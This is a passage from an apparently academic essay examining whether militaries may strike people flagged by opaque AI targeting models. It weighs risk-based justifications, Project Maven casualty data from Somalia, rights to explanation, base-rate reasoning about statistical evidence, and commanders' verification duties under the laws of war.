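Simpson and Müller have the most developed argument that the existence of a good reason is enough. They write about autonomous weapons, but their reasoning applies to any machine that helps to choose targets and sometimes chooses wrongly. They begin with the example of a bridge. Engineers cannot build one that will never fall, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If the engineer puts too much sand in the concrete and the bridge collapses, he is to blame. If it falls in a flood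 expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is acceptable. Mefloquine, an anti-malarial drug, can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, only figures for all patients can show whether the drug meets the standard. The company may owe compensation to Andy, a patient who hallucinates, and still have been right to sell the drug. On this model, the death of one plumber would not show that a targeting system was unacceptable. Simpson and Müller borrow Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is sometimes permissible, and violating it, which is not. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one infringes that worker's right. Simpson and Müller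 think that a sufficiently reliable weapon might likewise infringe a civilian's right, and that nobody would then be to blame for his death.

But a patient agrees to take a drug and hopes to benefit from it. Simpson and Müller consider a less comfortable comparison, a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The pedestrians never agreed to the danger and get nothing from the driving, so whenever a car runs one of them over, someone is to blame, usually a Toad. Civilians on the other side of a war seem to be in a rather similar position.

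Simpson and Müller answer this using a set of imaginary policies, two of them from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can intervene in several ways.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
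| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes life five times more dangerous for a million people in order to protect the rest. Lenman's "Precaution Thesis" rules F out, because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to take all reasonable precautions on behalf of each person exposed, and to be able to justify this by reasons that the person has. G benefits some people more than others but leaves nobody worse off than before. H would be fairer, and the government should choose it if it can. Simpson and Müller think that H has no military equivalent, because an army that sends machines takes its own soldiers out of danger but leaves the other side's civilians in some danger.

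Simpson and Müller's argument therefore depends on the risk that civilians in a war zone already face of being wrongfully killed by human soldiers, which they call r1. They call the risk from a force that also uses the machines r2. If r2 is lower, the civilians gain, just as villagers in a valley that floods gain from a dam even though the dam might burst. They argue that the army must make r2 lower than r1 and as low as the technology allows. They also refuse to let an army raise the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers, which some writers on war would allow.

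An army that meets these conditions can say to each resident before any strike, "You were already in danger from this war, and our system has reduced that danger." Unlike the speech to the people of Hiroshima that Nagel rejected, this justification appeals to the listener's own interests. The army can also offer it without knowing why the model flags the people it does. If this justification is good enough, premise 2 is false.

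One difficulty is that the danger may fall very unevenly among the residents. Imagine a district of 100,000 civilians in which human soldiers alone would wrongly kill 100, a risk of 1 in 1,000 for each resident. If the army adopts policy F and uses the new system, it wrongly kills only 50. But 40 of the dead come from a group of 2,000 people, among them plumbers and delivery drivers, whose work gives them records like a fighter's. Their risk has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Simpson and Müller compare the risks to the other side's civilians as a whole, which would hide this increase.

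The army could look for the problem by testing how often the model mistakes people in various occupations for fighters. But it can test only the groups somebody has thought of, and in the invented case nobody knows what raises the score. So an army may be entitled to use the risk argument for an opaque system, but the opacity makes it harder to find out whether the argument applies.

The officer must also meet the condition that r2 be as low as possible. If an hour with a drone camera would save some of the plumbers, an army that could spare the hour and did not has failed to reduce the risk as far as it could. In practice, reducing the risk often means looking for independent grounds, which she lacks. Someone who relies on the risk argument must therefore keep checking even when the system has a good record.

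After the strike, the plumber's brother might say that a low average risk is no comfort to him. Simpson and Müller could answer that people who would reasonably have accepted an arrangement beforehand cannot reject it just because it turned out badly for them. That is a good answer if the system did make the residents safer. Simpson and Müller say that whether such machines would do this is a "deep and difficult question", and they note that the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey disagree about it.

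### Evidence from Somalia

There is little public evidence on this, but Project Maven's early use in Somalia provides some. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, takes the date of Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase, December 2017, from Manson's book about the project. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so the two years before Maven's arrival could be compared with the two years after.

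Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Before Maven, about one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians, and afterwards more than one in five did. The minimum number killed per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and the other 19 to the higher toll per strike.

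The risk argument depends on both the danger of each strike and the number of strikes. A resident wants to know how likely the army is to kill her during the war, and a system that makes each strike safer may still make her less safe if it triples the number of strikes. Shabibi's investigation describes the rise in strikes as consistent with Maven's aims, which include finding more targets and finding them faster.

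However, the comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the rule that commanders must be nearly certain of not harming civilians. The White House refused to confirm or deny this. Amnesty International (2019) dated the surge in American air strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. So about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period fell under the looser rules. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

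Nobody outside the military can separate these causes, because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided. A fair test would compare the same war under the same rules with and without the software, or at least compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. A before-and-after count in a single country makes neither comparison. Any lesson for a model that scores people's phone records is also indirect, because the early software recognised objects in drone video.

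The counts are uncertain. An archived page of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gave 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the entire campaign since 2007, counting only those in incidents that American forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the reporting fair. The 25 and 79 in the new comparison add up to 104 for four years, which is more than the lower figure for the entire campaign, so the comparison probably uses broader criteria or later records. American forces had confirmed five civilian deaths. With estimates this far apart, the two sides could not agree on r1, let alone on whether r2 was lower.

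The data do not show that Maven made Somalis less safe, but they also do not support the claim that it made them safer. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi's investigation cites Manson's book as evidence that the first generation of Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Shabibi does not say that these figures apply to Somalia, where the project had gathered the drone video it first used to train its models. An army that makes the risk argument has to show that the risk fell, and someone in a Somali village has no way to check whether it did.

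Proof that a targeting system reduces risk would not tell victims why they were attacked. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker called Barakat and two friends were in the vehicle, on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review. Even if someone proved that Maven had made everyone in Syria safer, Barakat would still not know what the commander took his car for.

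### Explanation as a right

Philosophers have argued that, in civilian life, people subject to powerful institutions have a right to this kind of answer. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Its real-life example is a model that Washington, D.C., used from 2009 to rate teachers. The city sacked some of them partly because of their scores, and Sarah Bax, a maths teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure without being able to explain it.

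Vredenburgh thinks that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, be necessary for protecting it, and not impose too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistaken or unfair decisions. When an institution has power over people and they cannot avoid it, they can do none of this without knowing what the rules are and why anyone thinks them appropriate.

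She considers whether evidence of unfairness would be enough instead. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, recognized grounds for a discrimination complaint and filed one. Most applicants have no such father, and could not use the word "red" unless someone explained what the employer was using the test to find out. The plumber's family would be just as unable to use the figure of 0.92 without an explanation.

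A complete account of a complex model would be unintelligible to most people, and tailoring one to each person would burden the institution. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a high-level description of the rules and for reasons why those rules, or the decision made under them, are appropriate. If the model is opaque, engineers can sometimes build a simpler one with explicit rules and check that it gives the same results on new cases. Vredenburgh doesn't usually require an account of the motives behind a particular decision. For instance, the Australian government sent people debt notices after estimating their fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. The estimates were badly wrong for people with seasonal work, and anyone who knows the method can see why without knowing what any official was thinking.

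This would be of some use in the officer's district. If the army disclosed that driving a certain road every week raised a person's score, residents could point out that plumbers and bakers drive it too. But premise 2 requires something more specific. The army can easily state its rule that it attacks members of the armed group, and few people would dispute that rule, but the plumber's family dispute whether it applied to him. A seasonal worker with a debt notice can check the published method against his own payslips, whereas the plumber was killed before he could check anything.

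Lazar defends explanations for a different reason, which concerns power, the ability to control other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. A good result is not enough to make the use of power acceptable. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have authority, which on his view comes from the people who authorise them. If those people cannot find out how the powerful use their power, they cannot tell whether either condition is met. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random by computer, secretly and without keeping a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. He cannot show that he has any authority over you, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

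Lazar therefore thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. They need not explain every decision as it happens, but they must be able to explain when asked. Explaining how the system works in general may be enough, although the right level of detail depends partly on what is at stake in each decision. Lazar compares a community that acts on outputs it does not understand to someone who makes every decision by his horoscope and happens to do well. That person governs his own life less than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right.

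### An enemy who will be dead

These theories don't fit the man in the invented case well. He can't expect a say in the opposing army's targeting rules, as a citizen can in a welfare office's rules. He never authorised the army's power over him, and under Lazar's theory no explanation could give the army the authority it would need. Lazar also accepts that when a decision is right in substance, the person affected often has no valid complaint about how it was reached. If so, a liable fighter has no complaint, as the view that the facts are enough holds. The citizens of the officer's own country may still have a complaint, because the army kills in their name.

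Another difficulty is that armies have reason to keep their targeting rules secret. Vredenburgh wants people to know the rules so that they can adapt to them, but fighters would adapt too. An army that announced which phone habits raised a score would stop catching fighters who changed those habits. Civilians have a stronger claim to know the rules, and the laws of war already meet part of it, since they state publicly that civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting. The plumber kept to this rule and died because his journeys resembled someone else's. His neighbours can no longer protect themselves by staying out of the fighting, and the army doesn't know what else they should avoid, so it can't tell them.

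Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that even in civilian life, people in most cases have no such right, because its most plausible versions are either superfluous or impossible to satisfy. Their dilemma sounds even more convincing when applied to targeting. If the army has an ordinary intelligence file on a man, its duty to have good evidence already protects him, and a further right to hear that evidence adds little, especially since he will not be alive to hear it. If a neural network flagged him for reasons nobody can explain, the army cannot have a duty to explain them to him, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

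The point about impossibility is weaker in war than in banking. Nobody can oblige the officer to explain an inexplicable score, but she does not have to kill the man. A lender that gave up its opaque model would lose money and might make worse loans, and applicants might suffer too. An army that declines to strike a man on an unexplained score may let a fighter escape, and he may go on to kill people. But the army can choose to accept that risk, and often it can watch him for longer instead.

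The charge of superfluity is harder to answer, and I think the objector should accept most of it. Being told why he is about to die would do the man no good in Vredenburgh's sense, since he could not use the explanation to influence the rules, plan around them or appeal. But he has a right not to be killed unless he is liable, and stated reasons help to protect that right before the strike, because a colleague arguing for his life can challenge them. This argument does not require him to belong to the army's political community, or to survive. It also covers fighters, because when someone checks the grounds, nobody knows yet whether he is one.

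On this reading, premise 2 requires less than it first seemed to. Before the strike, someone on the army's side must have grounds for thinking this man liable, in a form that another person could examine and reject. It remains open whether a tested system's score is such a ground, since other people can examine the system's record even if they can't examine what led it to him. The reading also helps with the case of the analyst who has an informant's report and a photograph in a file that the officer has never seen. If the analyst checked the file and passed on the man's name because of it, the army had grounds and someone had tested them. If nobody used the file and the officer approved the strike on the score alone, the file shows only that she was right, which is also true of the sentry.

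## Whether a score is a reason to kill a particular person

According to premise 3 of the objection, an opaque output provides no considerations about the man that anyone could state to him. The obvious reply is for the officer to tell him, "A reliable system flagged you," and point to the system's record. Whether that gives her a reason to kill him depends on what proportion of the people the system flags are fighters, and on whether a fact about the group can count against one member.

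### How much a flag proves

Suppose a city has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The model flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 36,700 people flagged, 27,000 (73.6%) are fighters. The other 9,700 are civilians, even though the model wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred, because the city has about 32 civilians for every fighter.

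The model flags 90% of fighters, a figure that is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who are fighters. *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger, 2019) shows how far apart two such figures can be. According to the FBI, men committed about 79% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015. But even if a different man had committed each of those crimes, only about 0.6% of American men would have been violent aggressors that year.

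How strongly a flag suggests that someone is a fighter also depends on how many fighters are in the city. If the army used the same model in a city of the same size with only 3,000 fighters, it would correctly flag 2,700 people and wrongly flag 9,970, so only 21% of those flagged would be fighters. To know how strong the evidence is, an army must therefore estimate the number of fighters, which is hard when they hide among civilians.

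A score of 0.92 on the officer's screen means a 92% chance that the man is a fighter only if about 92 of every 100 people in the city with that score are fighters. If the engineers trained the model on a sample in which half the people were known fighters and did not correct for this, its scores would be too high in a city where 3% of people are fighters.

### Adding an observation

Now suppose that a drone crew sees the man carry a long crate into a building the army knows is an arms store. The crew would see this with half of the 27,000 flagged fighters, or 13,500, but with only 5% of the 9,700 flagged civilians, or 485. The chance that he is a fighter therefore rises to 13,500 in 13,985, or about 96.5%.

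The same calculation is quicker with odds. The flag gives odds of about 2.8 to 1 that he is a fighter, and the observation multiplies them by ten, to about 28 to 1. Without the flag, the observation would have raised his chance of being a fighter only from 3% to about 24%, so the flag is useful evidence.

But this calculation works only if the observation is independent of whatever made the model flag him. Suppose an analyst checks the man's phone records instead of sending a drone, and finds that he calls a known fighter twice a week. In the city as a whole, such calls may be ten times as common among fighters as among civilians. But if the model flags people because of those calls, nearly everyone on the list makes them, including the 9,700 civilians. The analyst can't use the calls to tell the flagged fighters from the flagged civilians, so the odds remain 2.8 to 1.

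Bolinger illustrates the mistake with a fleet of nine minivans and one motorcycle. Of these vehicles, 90% are very safe, because the minivans are safe and the motorcycle is not. Someone who can see that he is choosing the motorcycle would make the mistake if he reasoned that it must be safer than most motorcycles because it belongs to such a safe fleet.

The overlap will often be partial. If the analyst would find such calls for 90% of the flagged fighters and 60% of the flagged civilians, the calls raise the figure from 73.6% to about 81%. An officer who doesn't know what the model used cannot tell whether her new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, by one and a half, or not at all. The army could find out by checking past cases, if it learned afterwards who had really been a fighter. Even the drone crew's report may not be independent if someone has told them that the man is on the list,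 because they may then be quicker to mistake a box of pipes for a crate of rockets.

### Why courts want more than a frequency

Philosophers of law have long argued about whether a high enough frequency can justify a verdict against one person. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, discuss two standard examples. In one, a taxi hits a woman at night in a town where the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis, and she can't see its colour. An American civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet it seems wrong to make Red Taxi pay on this evidence alone. In the other, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner didn't take part. Convicting any one of them would be unjust, although each is 99% likely to be guilty.

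A flag gives about the same probability as the taxi figures, and the officer's 96.5% is lower than the figure for the prisoners. If a frequency can't justify a conviction, why should it justify a killing? The answer depends on what is wrong with the evidence in the taxi and prisoner examples.

Judith Jarvis Thomson answers that evidence against someone must have an appropriate causal connection with what he did. A red taxi hitting Jeanette caused the witness to report a red taxi, but it had no effect on Red Taxi's share of the market. David Enoch and his co-authors ask instead whether the evidence would have been different if the accusation had been false, which is known as a sensitivity test. If a green taxi had hit Jeanette, a reliable witness would not have reported a red one, but Red Taxi would still have run 75% of the taxis.

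The flag does better on these tests than the taxi figures, because the man's own calls and journeys produced it. If he is a fighter who drives down a certain road every Thursday to collect his orders, his membership caused the drive that raised his score, and he would not have had the score otherwise. If he is a plumber, his customers caused the drive. But the officer can't apply either test until she knows which he is. Schmidt and colleagues raise the same problem for judges, who have to decide whether evidence is good enough before they know whether it is misleading.

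They prefer Martin Smith's account, which asks whether we would need an explanation if the evidence existed but the accusation were false. Suppose a video shows a prisoner hitting the guard. If he was innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as someone tampering with the recording. No such explanation is needed if one of the 100 prisoners turns out to be innocent, because one of them had to be. The officer's flag is like the figures for the prisoners. Her staff expect 9,700 civilians to be on the list, so if a flagged person turned out to be a plumber, that would not show that anything had malfunctioned.

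Schmidt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. An American court considered its estimate when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. But Schmidt and colleagues argue that software comparing DNA may sometimes meet Smith's standard. By the same reasoning, a system that reliably recognises a rocket launcher in a man's hands might meet it too, because if he turned out to be holding a drainpipe, the mistake would need an explanation.

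No evidence is free of statistics, since even witnesses are wrong a certain proportion of the time. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, compares a witness who is 80% likely to be right about Alex with the fact that 80% of a group Alex belongs to are guilty. Only the witness's testimony seems to entitle us to accept that Alex is guilty. Bolinger suggests that this may be because of what is at stake if we are wrong, rather than a deep defect in statistics. So a probability alone can't show whether the officer's evidence is good enough.

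### Other people's conduct

Another explanation is that judging someone by a frequency fails to treat him as an individual. Jorgensen, the same philosopher under a later name, points out in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that risk scores used by courts report how often an outcome occurred among similar people in a database. The plumber's score similarly depends on what known fighters did. Jorgensen does not rule out all use of statistics in criminal law, but she holds that the law must be justifiable to each person subject to it, so one person's wrongdoing cannot weaken another's claim not to bear extra burdens.

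She therefore sets three conditions for using a fact about someone to predict crime. The fact must be something people can control, the authorities must be open about using it, and any burden that people can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to those same people. An opaque targeting model fails the second condition, and nobody can check whether it meets the first. Like the civilian right to an explanation, these conditions rest on what a state owes its own people, but the principle behind them is easier to apply to war. The fact that thousands of men with similar phone records are fighters is at most evidence that the plumber may be liable, and it does not make him liable.

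Jorgensen also argues that anyone who intends to harm a person needs resilient evidence, meaning evidence that further information would be unlikely to overturn, and that greater harms require more resilience. The officer's 73.6% is fragile, because it would fall to about 22% if a drone crew saw the man unload a boiler and a box of pipes, and a civilian was ten times as likely as a fighter to do this.

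If she knew what had raised the score, she would know where to look for such information. The US Naval Academy's *AI and the Laws of Armed Conflict* describes a hypothetical officer deciding whether to risk the life of someone who is 60% likely to be a civilian. If he knew the reasons for thinking the person was a civilian, he might find ways to reduce the harm to them. In the invented case, an officer who knew that the Thursday drive had raised the man's score could have someone watch where the man went.

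### From the courtroom to the battlefield

Some objections to statistical verdicts are really objections to punishment. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, even if the predictions are fair and accurate, partly because it conflicts with negative retributivism, which holds that nobody should suffer more punishment than they deserve. But an army that attacks a fighter is not punishing him. Enoch and his co-authors argue that people have less incentive to obey the law if courts convict them whatever they do, and this argument applies more easily to targeting. Most residents of the city still have a good reason to stay out of the fighting, because the model flags 90% of fighters and only 1% of civilians. But a plumber whose work alone would get him flagged has much less to gain from staying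 out.

Self-defence is a closer parallel to war than a trial is. A guilty person acquitted for lack of evidence may offend again, but a soldier who holds fire may be dead a minute later. Even so, Bolinger argues that someone acting in private self-defence may not kill a stranger merely because he is more likely than not to be an attacker. On a common view, killing an innocent person is much harder to justify than letting one die, so the stranger must be several times more likely to be an attacker than not. Odds of 2.8 to 1 may or may not be enough, and odds of 28 to 1 more plausibly are. Bolinger imagines a captive whom a villain will kill if a coin lands heads, and who could escape the risk by killing a fellow prisoner. Bolinger holds that she may not kill the prisoner, even if she is 60% confident that he arranged the whole thing.

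Bolinger deliberately sets aside decisions by institutions, and the officer's decision is more like one of those than like the captive's. The man isn't attacking her, and she may have several days to find him again. She is also using a method that the army applies to everyone on the list. If a flag alone justifies killing this man, it justifies killing all 36,700 people flagged, so she has to be ready to defend a policy that would kill 9,700 civilians. Unlike a private person defending herself, she is choosing between that policy and one that also requires the drone observation, which would reduce the civilian deaths to 485 and spare half of the flagged fighters.

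Bolinger also explains why mistakes about people in uniform are different. If I tell you that I don't need my car on Tuesday and you borrow it, I can't complain that you believed me, even if I turn out to need it. Similarly, someone who wears a violent gang's jacket loses much of his complaint if others take him for a member. *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* (2020) describes uniforms as a way for soldiers to identify themselves to the enemy. The plumber did not identify himself as a fighter by driving down a road, so he keeps his whole complaint. The same is true of a fighter's brother who phones him every evening, although his calls may look exactly like a subordinate's.

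### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

Armies were already killing people because of their patterns of behaviour before they used models like the officer's. Enemark's *Drone Violence as Wild Justice* distinguishes personality strikes, which target named individuals, from signature strikes, which target unidentified people because of how they behave. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* explains that observers watch people for several days before concluding that they are involved with a terrorist organisation, for example because they carry weapons at a place terrorists are known to frequent or talk to known terrorists. The paper accepts that killing an important and verified target may sometimes be necessary, but finds significant problems with signature strikes. Downey connects both kinds of strike with removing threats that are still impending or not yet fully substantiated.

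An opaque recommendation combines features of personality and signature strikes. The officer knows the man's name, as she would before a personality strike, but the army chose him by a pattern, as in a signature strike. Unlike the observers in a signature strike, she has no description of the pattern. They could say to the man, "You carried a rifle to that house on three nights running." This may be weak evidence if most men in the valley carry rifles and the house belongs to his uncle. Anyone who knows the valley can point that out, but they can't make a similar objection to a score of 0.92.

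Armies have reason to hide such patterns from fighters who would adapt to them, but Jorgensen, writing about policing, argues that this problem arises mainly when the sign is only loosely connected with the crime. Someone who stops buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate to avoid suspicion also finds it harder to make a bomb. A fighter who stops visiting the arms store similarly becomes less dangerous, but one who changes his SIM card does not. The signs an army most needs to hide are therefore often the weakest evidence. The objection also applies only to publishing the pattern, which an army could still share with its own officers.

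Emery, in *Probabilities towards death*, criticises the American military for replacing practical judgement with computation and treating ethical dilemmas as calculations. The figures for the invented city are useful because they show how many civilians the army would kill by relying on flags alone, which an officer looking at one name would not see. But she can't work out from them how many wrongful deaths would be too many.

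### An informant, a dog and a rule

*Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* argues that theorists of war discuss how much a combatant must know but neglect where the knowledge comes from. To test whether the source matters, suppose that the officer could learn about the same man from the model, an informant, a tracker dog or a written rule, and that each is right about three times in four.

The army trusts the informant, but he won't say how he knows that the man is a fighter. The officer can tell the man hardly more than she could with the score. But the informant has grounds, such as having seen the man at a meeting, and he could state them if he chose. The officer can offer the informant protection, ask him about someone whose role she already knows, or find out whether he has a grudge. If he is wrong, he lied or made a mistake, and someone can ask him about it later. None of this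 helps if she takes his word and orders the strike. People who find that acceptable have little reason to object to the score, and it seems better to say that neither his word nor the score is enough.

The dog is a harder case for the objector. Soldiers take it to where someone fired on a patrol, and it follows a trail to the man's door. Nobody knows exactly what it smelled, but the officer can tell him, "The dog followed a trail from the firing point to your house." That is a consideration about him, and he can answer it by saying that he walked past that morning or lent his coat to his nephew. People don't need to know how the dog works, because they know what kind of thing it responds to and why that matters.

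Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it covers the output of every system whose inner workings nobody understands. An opaque system that detects rifles in video is like the dog. The officer's model is different because nobody knows which facts about the man it responded to, so the man has nothing to answer. Even with the dog, soldiers would normally search the house before shooting anyone. Similarly, a flag can be a good reason to investigate the man, for example by watching or questioning him, without being a good enough reason to kill him.

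Finally, the rule could be to strike any man between 16 and 40 who is near the canal after curfew. The officer can state it completely, and if fighters use the canal at night, three in four of the men it selects may be fighters. But neither a man's age nor his being near the canal makes him liable to be killed, so being able to state the reason for a killing is not enough to justify it. A colleague can at least read the rule, see what is wrong with it and refuse to apply it. A model trained on the records of known fighters may have learned something very like it, since many known fighters are young men who go out at night. An officer who would never accept the written rule may then be applying a similar one each time she approves a name.

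## What a commander must be able to say before approving a strike

If a flag is a reason to investigate a man but not to kill him, the justification for a strike depends largely on what people do between the flag and the strike. Premise 4 of the objection holds that an approver without independent grounds cannot supply the reasons missing from the model's recommendation. Armies usually answer that a trained officer, bound by the laws of war, decides on every attack. Whether this meets the objection depends on what those laws require her to know and whether approvers actually find it out.

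### The duties of those who plan and decide

The most detailed targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined it, but *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) notes that a significant part of this law binds every state as customary law.

Article 51 provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers staff analysts and planners as well as the officer who gives the order. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is one. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means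 what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A platoon commander under mortar fire therefore has to verify less than an officer with a drone overhead and three days to decide.

If verification leaves doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 provides that "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." Read literally, this would rule out most attacks on people without uniforms, since some doubt nearly always remains. The United Kingdom declared that it would apply the rule only where "substantial doubt" remained after commanders had assessed their information, and that the rule did not override their duty to protect their own troops. Neither text gives a percentage, but an officer who knew that 26% of the people flagged in the invented city were civilians could hardly deny that her doubt was substantial. Once the drone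 crew had seen a man carry a crate into the arms store, the figure fell to 3.5%, and she could more reasonably say that she had resolved the doubt.

Even when the target is a fighter, the rule of proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" focus the rule on what the commander foresaw, not on how the attack turned out.

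Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, describes this standard as partly subjective, since it allows for the commander's training and situation, and partly objective, since a reasonable commander could have reached the same conclusion. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated a version of it in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

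Whether a commander meets this standard depends on her evidence. The sentry who shot at a distant figure and happened to hit a machine-gunner would fail it, and an officer whose informant and photograph were both convincing but wrong would pass. The standard does not give the target or his family a right to hear her reasons. But other people have to judge whether she was reasonable, so she needs something they can examine. In this respect the law is close to the modest reading of premise 2, on which someone on the army's side must have grounds that a colleague could test and reject.

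### Verifying a target without knowing why the model chose him

Scott Sullivan argues in the Lieber Institute article that explanations are part of how law works. A police officer must state her grounds for an arrest, a government agency must give reasons for a regulation, and judges write opinions. In the law of war, the legality of an attack often depends on whether the explanation given for it is true. An American naval handbook requires combatants to make an "honest determination" about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, based on all the relevant facts available. Sullivan thinks this is difficult for a commander who doesn't know the facts behind a system's output.

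An officer can check a recommendation without knowing its basis. If an anonymous caller tells the police that a lorry in a certain yard contains stolen televisions, they can open the lorry without knowing who called or how he knew. An officer with a drone can similarly watch the man the model flagged. Not knowing how the model works makes this harder, though not impossible, since she may not know where to look or whether her new evidence merely repeats what the model already used. Sullivan's argument therefore applies with full force only to an officer who has nothing but the recommendation, because she could verify it only by following the model's reasoning, which she cannot do.

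Kwik and Van Engers make a broader argument, which begins before a system is deployed. A state may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish between civilians and military targets, so it has to establish how reliable a new weapon is. The law does not demand perfect accuracy, since no weapon has ever achieved it. But an opaque model may do well in tests and then fail on a pattern they did not include, and engineers who cannot see what it has learned may miss the weakness. A commander who uses the system has to foresee its effects in order to take precautions and judge proportionality, which is hard if she does not know how crowds, bad weather or enemy deception affect it. The state must also be able to establish afterwards what went wrong.

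They conclude only that one could argue that no state can use fully opaque systems while remaining entirely within the law. "Fully opaque" means offering no interpretability at all, so the argument might not apply to an army that knew from testing roughly which kinds of data mattered most to its model.

They also demand less of the individual commander than the conclusion suggests. They think it unrealistic to expect her to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. She needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation", and the developers and testers are mostly responsible for giving her one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. A later inquiry blamed this largely on a failure to look for weaknesses during design, which left the operators unaware of a danger they could have guarded against.

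Kwik and Van Engers write mainly about robots and set aside purely digital decision-support systems. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that such systems have received comparatively little attention. The argument changes when applied to them, because a commander who releases a robot has to predict what it will do. The officer in the invented case already has the recommendation, and her missile will behave predictably, but she does not know whether she has the right man.

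Testing could still help her. If the army had discovered that its model often flags people who buy second-hand phones, she could have someone find out where the man got his. Knowing this would also help her trust the system only as far as its record warrants, which specialists call calibrated trust. But it would only give her a question about him, which she would still have to answer. An officer could fully satisfy Kwik and Van Engers by understanding how her system tends to fail, and still have no reason to give this man for the strike. An officer who knew nothing about the model but had watched him fire a rocket could tell him exactly why she ordered it, even if her army had broken the law by adopting the system without testing it.

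### Weighing a man of unknown rank

Proportionality requires the officer to know the man's role as well as whether he is a fighter. Killing the commander of a rocket unit may bring a large military advantage, while killing a man who delivers its meals brings very little. A score of 0.92 measures only how likely he is to belong to the group. If his neighbours will die with him, she has to be able to say what the army expected to gain, and "he was probably a member" is too vague to weigh against their lives.

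Uncertainty about the target also raises the number of civilians killed for each fighter. If the staff expect each strike on a flagged man's home to kill four bystanders, a hundred strikes would kill 400. But if 73.6% of the flagged men are fighters, about 26 of the hundred targets would themselves be civilians, so 426 civilians would die for 74 fighters. This is nearly six for each fighter instead of the four the staff expected. Lawyers may prefer to deal with mistaken targets under the rules on verification and doubt, but a commander who wants to know how many civilians her attacks will kill has to include them in the count.

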